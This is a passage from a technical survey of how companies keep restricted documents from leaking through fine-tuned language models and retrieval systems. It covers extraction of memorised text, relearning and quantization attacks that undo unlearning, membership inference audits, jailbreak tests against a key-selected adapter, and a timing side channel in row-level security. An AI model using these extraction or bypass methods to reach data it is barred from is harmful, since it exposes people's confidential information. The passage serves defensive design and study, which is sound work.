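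Filters also leave the memorised text in the weights, and so does training a model to withhold it. Liu and colleagues showed that such training leaves the text in place by comparing two published versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base version readily produced text from copyrighted books, while the version trained as an assistant produced very little. When they fine-tuned the assistant on one novelist's books, most of the text from other authors' books became extractable again. Before such fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching passage longer than 26 words. Afterwards, the longest matching passages from the models in the study exceeded 460 words.

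Liu and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The figure counts matches as short as five words, which can occur by chance, and the prompts contained detailed plot summaries that may have given away some of the wording. The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* adds comparisons with unrelated books, which put chance matches well below the reported results. However, passages of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of the matched text in its tests across authors, so the 85–90% figure is a poor measure of how much continuous text the models could reproduce. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and they are enough to show that the assistant's training had left the text in the weights.

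### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, $M$ a training procedure that involves some randomness, and $O$ any set of possible resulting models. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such $D$, $D'$ and $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

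A small $\varepsilon$ means training would probably have led to much the same model without the record. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, studying the model can multiply someone's odds that the record was present by at most $e$, or about 2.7. A person who began with even odds could become at most 73% confident that it was present.

Developers usually achieve this with a method called DP-SGD. At each training step, it limits how far any one example can move the weights, called clipping, then adds random noise to the combined change. Noor and colleagues used it with $\varepsilon = 5$ and extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even when the data held fifty copies of a value. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed extraction in some models, but with fifty copies, Gemma-3-1B output 83% of the values, compared with 62% without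 clipping.

The protection made the models less useful. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. VaultGemma-1B's accuracy fell to 32.4%, no better than guessing among the three answers.

For access control, the larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers one record, while Bob may be barred from a whole department's files. Suppose that the department has 50 related records in the training data. Call the full data $D_0$, and remove the records one at a time to get $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on up to $D_{50}$. Each neighbouring pair differs in one record, so the definition applies at every step. With $\delta = 0$, this gives

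$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_1) \in O] \le \dots \le e^{50\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_{50}) \in O]$$

A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for each record becomes $\varepsilon = 50$ for the group, which allows the department's files to change the probability of a behaviour by a factor of up to $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The guarantee would still hold if a revealing behaviour had a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of appearing without the files and was certain to appear with them. To keep $\varepsilon = 1$ for the whole group by this route, the company would need $\varepsilon = 0.02$ for each record, which requires much more noise.

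A nonzero $\delta$ makes matters worse, because the allowance also grows at each step. After $k$ records it reaches

$$\delta\, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this exceeds 1 at the thirteenth record. Since no probability can be greater than 1, the bound then rules out nothing.

A model can have a weak privacy guarantee and still not leak. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, the 50 copies of a phone number also formed a group of 50 records, so the chained bound was far too loose to guarantee anything. The noise still kept their attacks from recovering any of the numbers. A company relying on that result would be trusting that nobody finds a stronger attack.

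A "record" may also be smaller than a document. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes one fine-tuning experiment that protected sequences of 512 tokens and another that protected whole documents. With 512-token sequences, a budget review of 10,000 tokens is split into 20 records. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) recommends considering all the text from one user as a larger unit when a model trains on people's emails and documents.

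A company could apply differential privacy to the department's entire files as one record. A strong guarantee would then require training to produce almost the same model with or without those files, so Alice would gain almost nothing from training on them. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals to everyone, but the company wants the model to reveal these facts to Alice and withhold them from Bob.

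### Revoking access after training

Suppose the company fine-tuned its model on the budget review in March, when all staff could read it. In June, merger talks begin and an administrator restricts the review to Alice. The search follows the new access list, but the weights haven't changed since March, so Bob can still ask the model for the figure.

Under the rule Bhatt and colleagues propose, only Alice may now use the model, no matter how many other documents it was trained on. The company must withdraw it from everyone else, retrain it without the review, or try to make it unlearn the review's contents.

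*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains why further training so often undoes unlearning. Most unlearning methods change the dominant patterns of activity inside a model, which further training easily restores, and leave the minor patterns almost untouched. A method that targeted the minor patterns instead made the knowledge harder to recover in tests that included biology and cybersecurity.

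Knowledge can also return without further training. Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds its weights to a smaller set of values. At 4 bits, each stored weight has only 16 possible values. If unlearning changed a weight only slightly, the old and new weights can round to the same value. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it requires no special prompts or access to the training process. A company might even restore the knowledge by accident while trying to reduce its computing costs. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), 4-bit models generally retained more of the supposedly forgotten material than 8-bit ones.

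Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better, though not equally well on all material. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale*, 4-bit quantization raised a score for verbatim memory of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8, but left the score for books at about 0.9. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a method whose compressed models sometimes scored better on forgetting than the uncompressed models. These tests cover only the attacks the researchers tried, so a different attack may still recover the material.

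### Style and facts

Much of this risk may be avoidable, because companies often fine-tune models to teach style. A model can learn the layout and tone of a budget review without learning what Project X earned, and retrieval can supply the figures when someone needs them.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, provide some support for this. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones called an adapter. They trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model and searched them for plagiarism. When the training data held twenty copies of each paper, more than half of the texts from a fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased copying, while the rate with LoRA stayed near zero.

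But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, with adapters of the same rank (the setting that determines their size), and one of their models supplied 98% of the values after fifty copies. The tests probably explain part of the difference. Wang and Li let the models write freely, whereas Noor and colleagues supplied the words that came just before a particular secret. A model that seldom recites its training data unprompted may still complete a record for someone who knows how it begins. Noor and colleagues had also trained their models to fill in exactly those values, which made the values easier to learn.

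A company that fine-tunes for style may expose little of what its documents mention only in passing, because facts that appeared once were rarely extractable in the small models. But Furukawa and Oprea used conversations that taught a model to help with letters and insurance questions, and the model still learned some people's addresses. Other companies want the model to absorb facts, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieval does. A company that wants only style can more safely train on documents that every user of the model is already allowed to read.

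## Separating knowledge by who may use it

A company that fine-tunes a model on restricted information can still control which weights each request uses. It can deny someone access to the whole fine-tuned model, or it can divide the restricted information among several sets of weights and load only those the person may use. Both methods check permissions before the model runs, so neither depends on detecting secrets in its answers.

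### Choosing documents and users together

The all-documents rule from Bhatt and colleagues limits a fine-tuned model to people who may read all its sensitive training documents. This rule is easy to apply when an administrator names the intended users in advance, because software can go through the documents once and keep only those whose access lists include every intended user.

If a model's users aren't chosen in advance, each document added to its training data may exclude someone from using it. A model for the entire company could learn only from documents that all staff may read, while a separate model for each employee would cost too much. To find a compromise, Bhatt and colleagues turn the access lists into a graph that links each person to every document they may read. A department can replace individual people in the graph if its members have the same permissions.

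Suppose A, B and C may read document D1, A and B may also read D2 and D3, and only A may read D4. A group can share a model if every person in it has a link to every document in the training set. Such a complete pairing is called a biclique. This graph has three candidates that nobody could enlarge:

| People | Documents they may all read | Links |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D1 | 3 |
| A, B | D1, D2, D3 | 6 |
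| A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 4 |

Pairing {A, B} with {D1, D2, D3} gives the most links, so the company would train on those three documents and give the model to A and B. C gets no fine-tuned model, and A's model learns nothing from D4. Counting links treats all documents as equally useful, which they rarely are. Bhatt and colleagues suggest a later extension that gives more weight to important documents or users.

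Finding the biclique with the most links is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that takes each distinct access list as a starting group, collects every document the whole group may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It then keeps the result with the most links. In the worst case, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of documents.

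In the example, the access list {A, B} leads to the best answer. The shortcut can fail when the best group doesn't match any single list. If A, B and C may read one document and A, B and D may read another, grouping A and B with both documents gives four links. The software starts only from the two lists of three people, so the best group it finds has only three. Bhatt and colleagues expect good results in companies where a few lists govern most documents.

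Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many documents or employees the product's customers have to leave out.

### Adapters for separate groups of documents

Adapters avoid the all-or-nothing choice. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ of the original model unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, here called $U$ and $V$. For an input $x$, the layer's output becomes

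$$h = W_0x + UVx$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, in which $U$ has eight columns and $V$ has eight rows, holds 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Fine-tuning changes only $U$ and $V$, so leaving out the term $UVx$ restores the original model exactly.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses this property for access control. It divides a collection of documents among adapters and combines adapters according to each user's permissions. Suppose only the finance adapter has learned from Project X's budget review. When Bob asks a question, the system leaves that adapter out, so no wording of his question can bring its weights into the calculation. To delete a document, the company retrains the adapter that learned from it.

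A user may have permission for dozens of adapters, and applying all of them at once lowers the quality of the answers. A component called a router can instead pick the adapter best suited to each input. But a router trained on examples from every department may leak information about them, as Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) warn in *SEQR*. Their method needs no such training. It measures the strength of each adapter's response to an input by the length of the vector $UVx$, corrects for that adapter's usual level, and picks the strongest.

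SEQR also reduces the computation needed for this comparison by giving all adapters the same random, frozen $V$. In an example with a thousand adapters, choosing one takes about 64,000 arithmetic operations instead of 66 million. Across ten language tasks, adapters with a shared $V$ were about as accurate on average as adapters with their own. The system should compare only the adapters that the user may use. Otherwise, Bob could learn from the choice of adapter alone that his question resembles something in the finance files.

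### Users with several permissions

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to serve people who may read records from more than one security domain. A security domain is a set of records that all require the same permission. For example, Alice might be allowed to read both the finance and sales domains.

With Activate, the company trains one adapter for each domain. When Alice asks a question, the system runs the finance and sales adapters and averages their outputs. With Merge, the company trains the same adapters but combines their weights in advance, so Alice's request uses a single finance-and-sales adapter. With Union, it trains a new adapter on the finance and sales records together.

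Union gave the best answers but can require far more training. With $n$ domains there are $2^n - 1$ non-empty combinations. Ten domains have 1,023, and each domain's records belong to 512 of them. A company needs adapters only for the combinations its employees hold, and Jayaraman and colleagues expect these to be far fewer.

Activate and Merge, which require less training than Union, suffer from interference, in which separately trained adapters disrupt each other. Activate's performance collapsed beyond two domains, and Merge's got steadily worse as the number of domains grew. Union maintained its performance beyond four domains.

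One possible explanation for interference is that the adapters change the weights in overlapping directions. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) compared ordinary averaging with a merging method that accounts for direction, to test whether this would help. The method splits each adapter's change into a direction and a size and combines these separately. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, merged pairs of adapters for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.532% with both methods. Merged groups of three scored 0.527% with averaging and 0.525% with the new method.

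Scores this close to zero leave little room for one method to beat the other, so the experiment is weak evidence against the explanation. The researchers also found that the angle between two adapters' changes predicted when the merging methods would agree, but not how well a merged adapter would answer. They suspect that interference arises in the nonlinear steps between the model's layers, which comparing the weights alone doesn't capture.

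### What the separation guarantees

Jayaraman and colleagues define correct enforcement by the weights that produce an answer. Let $S_u$ be the domains that user $u$ may read, and $W_{S_u}$ the weights that training on those domains changed. A response is relevant to $S_u$ if the model generates it with $W_{S_u}$ and no other weights except those that belong to no particular domain, such as the original model's. The system enforces access control correctly if every response to every user $u$ is relevant to $S_u$.

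The proof that the three methods meet this definition relies on how they train and load adapters. During training, the system sends each domain's records only to the adapters meant for that domain or for a combination that includes it. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the user's domains and loads only the matching adapters. The proof assumes that the system identifies users correctly and that nobody can tamper with the lookup.

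"Relevant" has an unusual meaning here, because it does not depend on what the answer says. If Alice asks the finance adapter about football, its reply still counts as relevant. Suppose an employee copies Project X's revenue into meeting minutes and files them under sales. Bob, who works in sales, can then get the figure from the sales adapter, and that answer is relevant too. He could also open the minutes himself, so the adapter is reproducing an existing filing mistake.

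### Auditing the separation

Software may still load the wrong adapter, so Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit in the form of a game. The auditor logs in as a user with access to one set of domains, $S_u$, and asks a question about them. The auditor then asks the same question as a user with access only to a different set, $S_v$, that has no domain in common with the first. If the system works, the responses should differ in how much they reflect the records in $S_u$. Over many questions, the audit requires

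$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{relv}(f(q), S_u) \ominus \operatorname{relv}(f(q), S_v)\big] \ge \alpha$$

Here $f(q)$ is the response to question $q$ under each user's permissions, $\operatorname{relv}$ is a score from 0 to 1, and $\ominus$ compares scores, for example by subtraction. The auditor chooses the threshold $\alpha$.

The Utility Gap Index measures how much answer quality changes when the system answers questions about one domain with another domain's adapter. The Domain Distinguishability Index measures how well a membership inference attack, run with one domain's adapter active, can tell that domain's training records from another's. The main version of this index is the probability that the attack gives a random record from the active domain a higher score than a random record from the other domain, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

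The researchers tested both measures on five datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when each user can access two domains. The utility gaps are differences in the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer, except for PubMedQA, where they are differences in BLEU, a word-overlap score. The results in the last column come from an attack that compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model.

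| Dataset | Domains | Gap, Activate | Gap, Merge | Gap, Union | Distinguishability, Union |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP: questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| RCV1: Reuters news articles | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
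| PubMedQA: medical articles | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 in exact answers between authorised and unauthorised users enough to infer that access control is working. Activate and Merge fall well short of this on GPQA and RCV1, although they load the correct adapters, because interference makes the authorised user's answers worse and so closer to the unauthorised user's. A small gap may therefore mean that the model answers poorly, not that the separation has failed.

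PubMedQA has almost no utility gap for a different reason. Its ten domains are groups of similar articles made with the k-means clustering algorithm. All the articles come from one collection and share a format and much of their medical vocabulary, so an adapter trained on one group can answer questions about another almost as well. But each adapter fits its own training records slightly better than other records, and a membership test can detect this difference even when the written answers are equally good.

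The measured separation also depends on the strength of the attack. When each user had access to one domain, a simple attack based on the model's prediction error scored 0.81 on PubMedQA, while the attack with a reference model scored 1.00. An auditor who used only the simple attack might wrongly conclude that the separation was poor.

A high score doesn't rule out a leak either, because it measures how differently an adapter treats its own training records from other records on average. Suppose the sales adapter has also learned from one finance record, and an auditor compares the sales records with a thousand finance records, including that one. That record is in only a thousandth of the comparisons, so it can lower the score by at most 0.001. The audit could show nearly perfect separation even if the adapter reveals Project X's revenue.

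Jayaraman and colleagues want a score near 1, but Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues interpret the same measure in almost the opposite way. Their adapters for three SimpleQA subjects scored 0.65 on average, and because this is above chance, they conclude that dividing knowledge among adapters does not guarantee privacy. Whether a high score is a problem depends largely on who can query the adapter. If Alice may read the finance files, little is lost when she discovers which of them the finance adapter was trained on, but it would be a leak if Bob, who may not read them, discovered the same thing.

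### Combining two models' predictions

Separate adapters keep out restricted facts, but also anything else a user could have learned from the restricted documents. The loss in accuracy was largest on SimpleQA. When Jayaraman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B new questions, an adapter trained on all ten subjects gave exactly the right answer 17% of the time, compared with 2% for separate adapters. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 60% to 49%. On RCV1, which has far more training data, it barely changed. The large utility gaps on SimpleQA must therefore come mostly from questions the adapters had already seen in training.

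*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) aims to keep a model's general skills while withholding secrets. It divides a company's access levels into two groups and trains a model on each. Both models should learn how to write a company email, but only the one trained on the group that includes finance should learn Project X's revenue. The system combines their predictions so that a token is likely only if both models assign it a high probability.

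For a given context, let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to token $t$, and $n$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. DOMBA first divides each probability by a typical one, the geometric mean over the vocabulary:

$$r_i(t) = \frac{p_i(t)}{\left(\prod_{t'} p_i(t')\right)^{1/n}}$$

It then takes the smaller of the two results for each token and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p(t) = \frac{\min(r_1(t), r_2(t))}{\sum_{t'}\min(r_1(t'), r_2(t'))}$$

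Suppose the text so far is "Project X earned $". Model 1 has learned the figure and gives "7" a probability of 90%. Model 2 gives it 10%, and both models assign the same relative probabilities to all other tokens. Averaging the two models' probabilities would give "7" a probability of 50%, so Bob could easily discover the figure by asking several times.

Taking the smaller of the raw probabilities would also give "7" a 50% probability. Because model 1 is confident in "7", its probability for each other token is one ninth of model 2's. The minimum is therefore 10% for "7" and a combined 10% for everything else, so "7" gets half the total. Dividing by the typical probability corrects this, because model 1's typical probability is also about one ninth of model 2's. The final probability of "7" is then about 10%, the same as from a model that never learned the figure.

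Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the two models gives a tighter worst-case bound than taking the minimum on how far the combined model can favour a token beyond the less informed model. To let finance staff see the figure, the developers further train a version of model 2 on finance's documents. Both models then favour "7", so the combined model can output it. Each access level needs its own version, which the company can store as an adapter.

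The researchers tested DOMBA on film reviews, treating each of 50 films as an access level, and on recipes for ten kinds of dish. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new recipes the user was allowed to see, DOMBA scored 16.9, compared with 27.9 for separate models and 15.6 for one unprotected model trained on everything. On film reviews, the figures were 42.5, 54.2 and 41.6. In both tests, DOMBA closed most of the gap between the separate models and the unprotected one.

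To test for leaks, the researchers used an attack designed to distinguish cast members' names or distinctive ingredients from substitutes. The attack scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on film reviews against DOMBA, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against the unprotected model, where 0.5 is chance. The protection was substantial but incomplete. The researchers tested a 117-million-parameter model from 2018, partly because newer models' training data would probably already include information about the films.

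The method also requires every secret to stay within one of the two groups. If sales and finance both have Project X's revenue in their files, they must go in the same group, or both models will learn it and the minimum will let it through to everyone. If sales shares another secret with customer support, support must join that group too. In a company where every department shares something sensitive with another, all of them can end up in one group. Segal and colleagues suspect that most organisations have topics separate enough to avoid this, but they leave the question to future research.

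### Adapters selected by a key

Permissioned LLMs relies on surrounding software to authenticate the user and identify the right adapter. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, LOCKET, instead chooses the adapter using a secret key at the start of the prompt. The organisation adds the key as a single token to its private copy of the model's vocabulary. A small trained network takes the base model's internal state at that token and selects an adapter. With a valid key, it selects an adapter trained on the original documents. For any other input, it selects a fallback adapter trained either on a scrubbed version of the same documents or with differential privacy.

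SudoLM trains the model itself to respond to a credential, whereas LOCKET keeps the protected knowledge in a separate adapter. LOCKET selects an adapter using the base model's state at the key's position. Text later in the prompt cannot change the selection, because the model processes text from left to right and that state depends only on the key and the marker before it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried each of the 128,259 tokens in one model's vocabulary at that position, and only the key selected the protected adapter. In a separate test, LOCKET selected the correct adapter for all 3,922 prompts, which included jailbreaks and genuine keys in the wrong place.

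The fallback adapter can still leak private information even when the system chooses the right adapter. In one test on legal cases, the attacker used the model to choose a missing name from 50 candidates. The attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. Some of the success without the key may come from clues in the surrounding text. In a membership test on Llama-3.2-1B, the fallback adapter scored 0.63 after scrubbing and 0.50, which is chance, with differential privacy.

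Scrubbing leaves Project X's revenue figure in place, so Bob might get it from the scrubbed fallback adapter without any key. The company could avoid this by using the original model, with no adapter, to answer requests that lack a valid key.

Like a ticket in a capability system, the key lets anyone who steals it use the protected adapter until the company replaces the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also leave open whether an attacker could fool the trained network in other ways, such as by adapting their attempts over several messages. A company that already authenticates its users can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the adapter with a lookup table in ordinary code.

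### Cost and revocation

The methods require different amounts of work when permissions change. In the table, a combination is a set of domains that at least one employee may read.

| Method | What the company trains | When a person loses access | When it must remove a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-documents rule | One model for each chosen group | Withdraws the whole model from them | Retrains the model |
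| Activate | One adapter per domain | Stops loading that domain's adapter for them | Retrains one adapter |
| Merge | One adapter per domain, then merges them for each combination | Switches them to a smaller combination | Retrains one adapter and repeats its merges |
| Union | One adapter per combination | Switches them to a smaller combination | Retrains every adapter that includes the domain |
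| DOMBA | Two models, with a version for each access level | Switches them to another version | Retrains one model, the versions built on it and the document's own version |
| LOCKET | One adapter per key, a fallback and a selector | Replaces the key for everyone who shares it | Retrains the keyed adapter and the fallback |

The all-documents rule is simple to enforce, but a small change in permissions can have a large effect. If B loses access to D3 in the earlier example, B must stop using the model. The company could retrain on D1 and D2 for A and B, which gives four links. Training on all four documents for A alone also gives four links, so the method no longer gives a single best choice.

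With adapters, changing a person's permissions is usually quick if an adapter for the new combination exists. If nobody else has that combination, a company using Merge or Union must create one or give the person an adapter that covers less than they are allowed to read. Removing a document takes longer. Retraining an adapter from scratch avoids the uncertainty of unlearning, because the base model never learned from the document during fine-tuning. But with Union and ten domains, the company might have to retrain as many as 512 adapters to remove one file. It must also delete the old copies, since anyone who loads one can still retrieve what it learned.

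The methods differ less in the compute they need to run, except for DOMBA, which has to run two models for every answer. LOCKET adds less than 4% to the time a full answer takes. A merged or Union adapter needs about as much compute as an adapter for one domain, whereas Activate has to run several adapters.

A company could recover some shared learning by first training a common adapter and then separate ones for restricted domains, as Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues do. The common adapter contributes to everyone's answers, so the all-documents rule applies to it.

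These methods suit companies with a few large, stable groups. Jayaraman and colleagues say that their method does not support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains and scales poorly beyond a handful of them. Ordinary file systems allow a different access list for every document, and employees change those lists whenever they share a file. A company that trained adapters to match these lists would have to keep retraining them, or combine many lists into broad domains and leave out the documents that don't fit.

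## Which documents may enter the context

Unlike adapters, retrieval can easily support a different access list for each document. Project X's budget review can be in the same search index as the staff handbook, as long as the software keeps passages from the review out of any prompt used to answer Bob, who isn't allowed to read it.

### From a file to a prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the application splits each file into passages, also called chunks, since a whole report would fill the context with irrelevant text. A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. The application stores each embedding in an index, along with the passage and a note of where it came from.

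The software has to record permissions when it splits documents into passages for the index. The budget review's access control list is attached to the whole file, so a paragraph taken from it has no list unless the software copies the list over. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a design for companies where several groups, called tenants, share one index. The software tags each document with its tenant's attributes on arrival, and every passage inherits the tags.

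When Bob asks how Project X did last year, the application converts his question into an embedding and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Comparing the question with every passage in a large collection would take too long, so many systems use an approximate search that follows stored links between similar passages. A ranking model may then reorder the candidates, and the application copies the best few into the prompt.

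None of these steps depends on who is asking. Arceo and Narsing write the set of documents that a secure search should return to user $u$ for question $q$ as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

Here $D$ is the collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access policy. An ordinary search applies only the relevance condition. When Arceo and Narsing left out the access condition, 98% to 100% of their test queries returned another tenant's data.

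### Where identity comes in

To apply the second condition, the search needs a reliable value for $u$. Microsoft describes more than one way to supply it in Azure AI Search, its search service. The application can pass in a user or group name as a string, which the search compares with the strings stored beside each document. Alternatively, the search can take the identity from the login token sent with the query. The first method works with any version of the service, but if a bug passes Alice's name when Bob searches, he gets her results. With either method, the name should not come from the conversation, because Bob can type any name there.

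The check must also run on a machine that Bob does not control. Some applications run the cycle of model calls and searches on the user's device, where a modified program could skip the filter. Arceo and Narsing move that cycle to the server. They also assume that the model may leak anything in its context, so the server must finish every check before it assembles the prompt. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) likewise argues that permission decisions should be deterministic and stay outside the model.

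Checking Bob's role when he logs in is too coarse, because it establishes only that he may use the assistant, not which passages the search may return to him. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of defences, describes a shift from role checks before retrieval to finer checks inside the pipeline. Long conversations also need repeated checks, because Bob may lose access by Wednesday to a passage that entered the context on Monday.

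### Four places to put the filter

A company can apply the access policy before the search (by choosing which index to search), during the search, inside a database, or after the search. The table compares these options.

| Method | How it works | What a change of permission requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter inside the search** | The search engine skips passages whose tags exclude the user | New tags on the affected passages | The tags may be wrong or out of date |
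| **Separate indexes** | The application searches only the indexes open to the user | Moving passages, or opening and closing whole indexes | Documents with unusual access lists fit no index |
| **Row-level security** | The database applies a stored policy to every query on a table | A new policy, or new entries in the data it reads | Response times can reveal hidden rows |
| **Filter after the search** | The application drops forbidden passages from the results | Nothing, if it asks the live permission system | Few or no results may remain |

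Separate indexes resemble the separate adapters that Jayaraman and colleagues tested, but they are easier to combine. If Alice may read finance and sales documents, the application can search both indexes and merge the two ranked lists. The indexes don't interfere with each other, and the company needs one for each domain instead of one for each combination. A document that three people from different departments share is still awkward, because it needs either its own tiny index or a copy in several others.

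Filtering inside an approximate search is more complicated than the table suggests. The stored links that lead to a permitted passage may run through forbidden ones, so a search that skips forbidden passages can miss good results. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) surveys ways to avoid this, including building extra indexes for common groups of users and dividing the data by access list.

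### What late filtering loses

Suppose that Bob may read 5% of the passages in an index, and that permission has nothing to do with relevance. The search returns ten passages, and the application then drops the ones he may not read. Each passage has a 95% chance of being forbidden, so the chance that none survives is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Six times in ten, the assistant has no documents to work from, even if one of Bob's own files, ranked slightly lower, contains a good answer.

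The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates. OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, recommends fetching two to three times the number needed, which works for people who may read a third to a half of the collection. With thirty candidates, Bob still gets no passages 21% of the time and only 1.5 on average. The application would have to fetch 200 candidates for him to get ten on average.

Permission and relevance are seldom independent in practice. Bob mostly asks about his own work, so passages he may read usually rank high, but when he asks about a project he is barred from, forbidden passages take many of the top places. The more forbidden passages compete for those places, the more permitted ones late filtering can miss. In Liu's test of conversation memory, late filtering found exactly as much permitted material as early filtering, because the application fetched twenty notes at a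 time and the eight distracting notes never filled that window. Arceo and Narsing measured recall, the share of the relevant passages that reached the top five. With late filtering, it fell from 1.000 in an index of 100 passages to 0.002 in an index of 50,000. They recommend search engines that apply the filter during the search, which avoids this loss.

The advantage of late filtering is that the application can get current decisions from the permission system on a few dozen candidates. In OpenFGA's early alternative, the application requests a list of every document the user may read and passes it to the search, which works well only when the list is fairly short. A company can combine the two by filtering inside the search with stored tags, then checking the remaining documents against the live permission system. The second check removes documents that the user has lost access to since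 the tags were written, but it cannot recover a document that Bob gained access to this morning, because the old tags have already excluded it.

### What two well-known figures measure

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, an October 2026 survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that checking access late is far riskier than checking it early. They cite one result showing that fetching passages and filtering them afterwards exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, and another showing that row-level security reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero.

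The 86.1% comes from *Authorization-First Retrieval*, a 2026 paper by Namboothiri, who argues that permissions should determine the candidates before the search ranks them. According to an appendix to the survey, the figure counts unauthorised passages retrieved. The appendix lists leaks in the answers, measured by keyword matching, separately at 41.3% and 29.5%. All of these rates fell to zero when authorisation came first.

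If a search returns ten passages and users are allowed to read 82% of the collection, about 86% of searches will fetch at least one forbidden passage, assuming again that permission and relevance are independent. A high retrieval figure may therefore reflect the mix of permitted and forbidden passages in the index more than how well the filter worked.

A passage that the application fetches and then drops is a much smaller problem than one that the model reads, because it cannot affect the answer. It may still remain in a log or pass through an outside ranking service. The keyword leaks suggest that the model read forbidden passages in some of Namboothiri's tests. This would happen if the system redacted the answer after the model had written it, a defence that Namboothiri also discusses. In Liu's memory test and the experiments by Arceo and Narsing, the late filter ran between the search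 and the prompt and let nothing forbidden through. The survey's warning applies fully only to filters that run after the model.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. The first kept embeddings and permissions in separate tables and combined them in application code. The second kept everything in one PostgreSQL database and used a single query. In a simulation of 1,000 queries that modelled bugs in the application's filter, the first design leaked 0.2% of the time and the second never did.

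That is a difference of two queries. A system that still leaked on 0.2% of queries would have about a 14% chance of showing no leaks in 1,000 queries. More importantly, the rate in the first design depends on which bugs the simulation included, so it can't be used to estimate how often real systems leak.

The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print does not use row-level security in the usual sense. It is an ordinary database query with conditions that name the tenant and the permitted users, and a programmer could leave out a condition. With true row-level security, an administrator attaches the policy to the table, and the database applies it to every query, even one written without those conditions. That is a good reason to prefer row-level security, but the experiment did not measure the benefit.

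The comparison supports keeping documents and permissions together. In the divided design, an average of 3.54 milliseconds passed between an update to a document's metadata and the matching update to its embedding, and a search in that gap could use old data. The single database changes both at once. It was also faster for searches filtered by tenant and category, taking 0.46 milliseconds compared with 1.77.

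### Row-level security and the clock

Row-level security can behave like a late filter even if no one chose that design. PostgreSQL's planner decides the order in which the parts of a query run. Running the access policy first is safest, but it often prevents the database from using its indexes and forces it to read the whole table. PostgreSQL therefore allows certain operations to run before the policy if they have no visible side effects. These include checking whether one value is equal to, greater than or less than another.

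Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, show how a user can read hidden data from the timing. Let $T$ be a table, $T_P$ the same table under policy $P$, and $Q(T)$ the rows that match query $Q$ before the policy applies. When the query runs first, the total time is roughly

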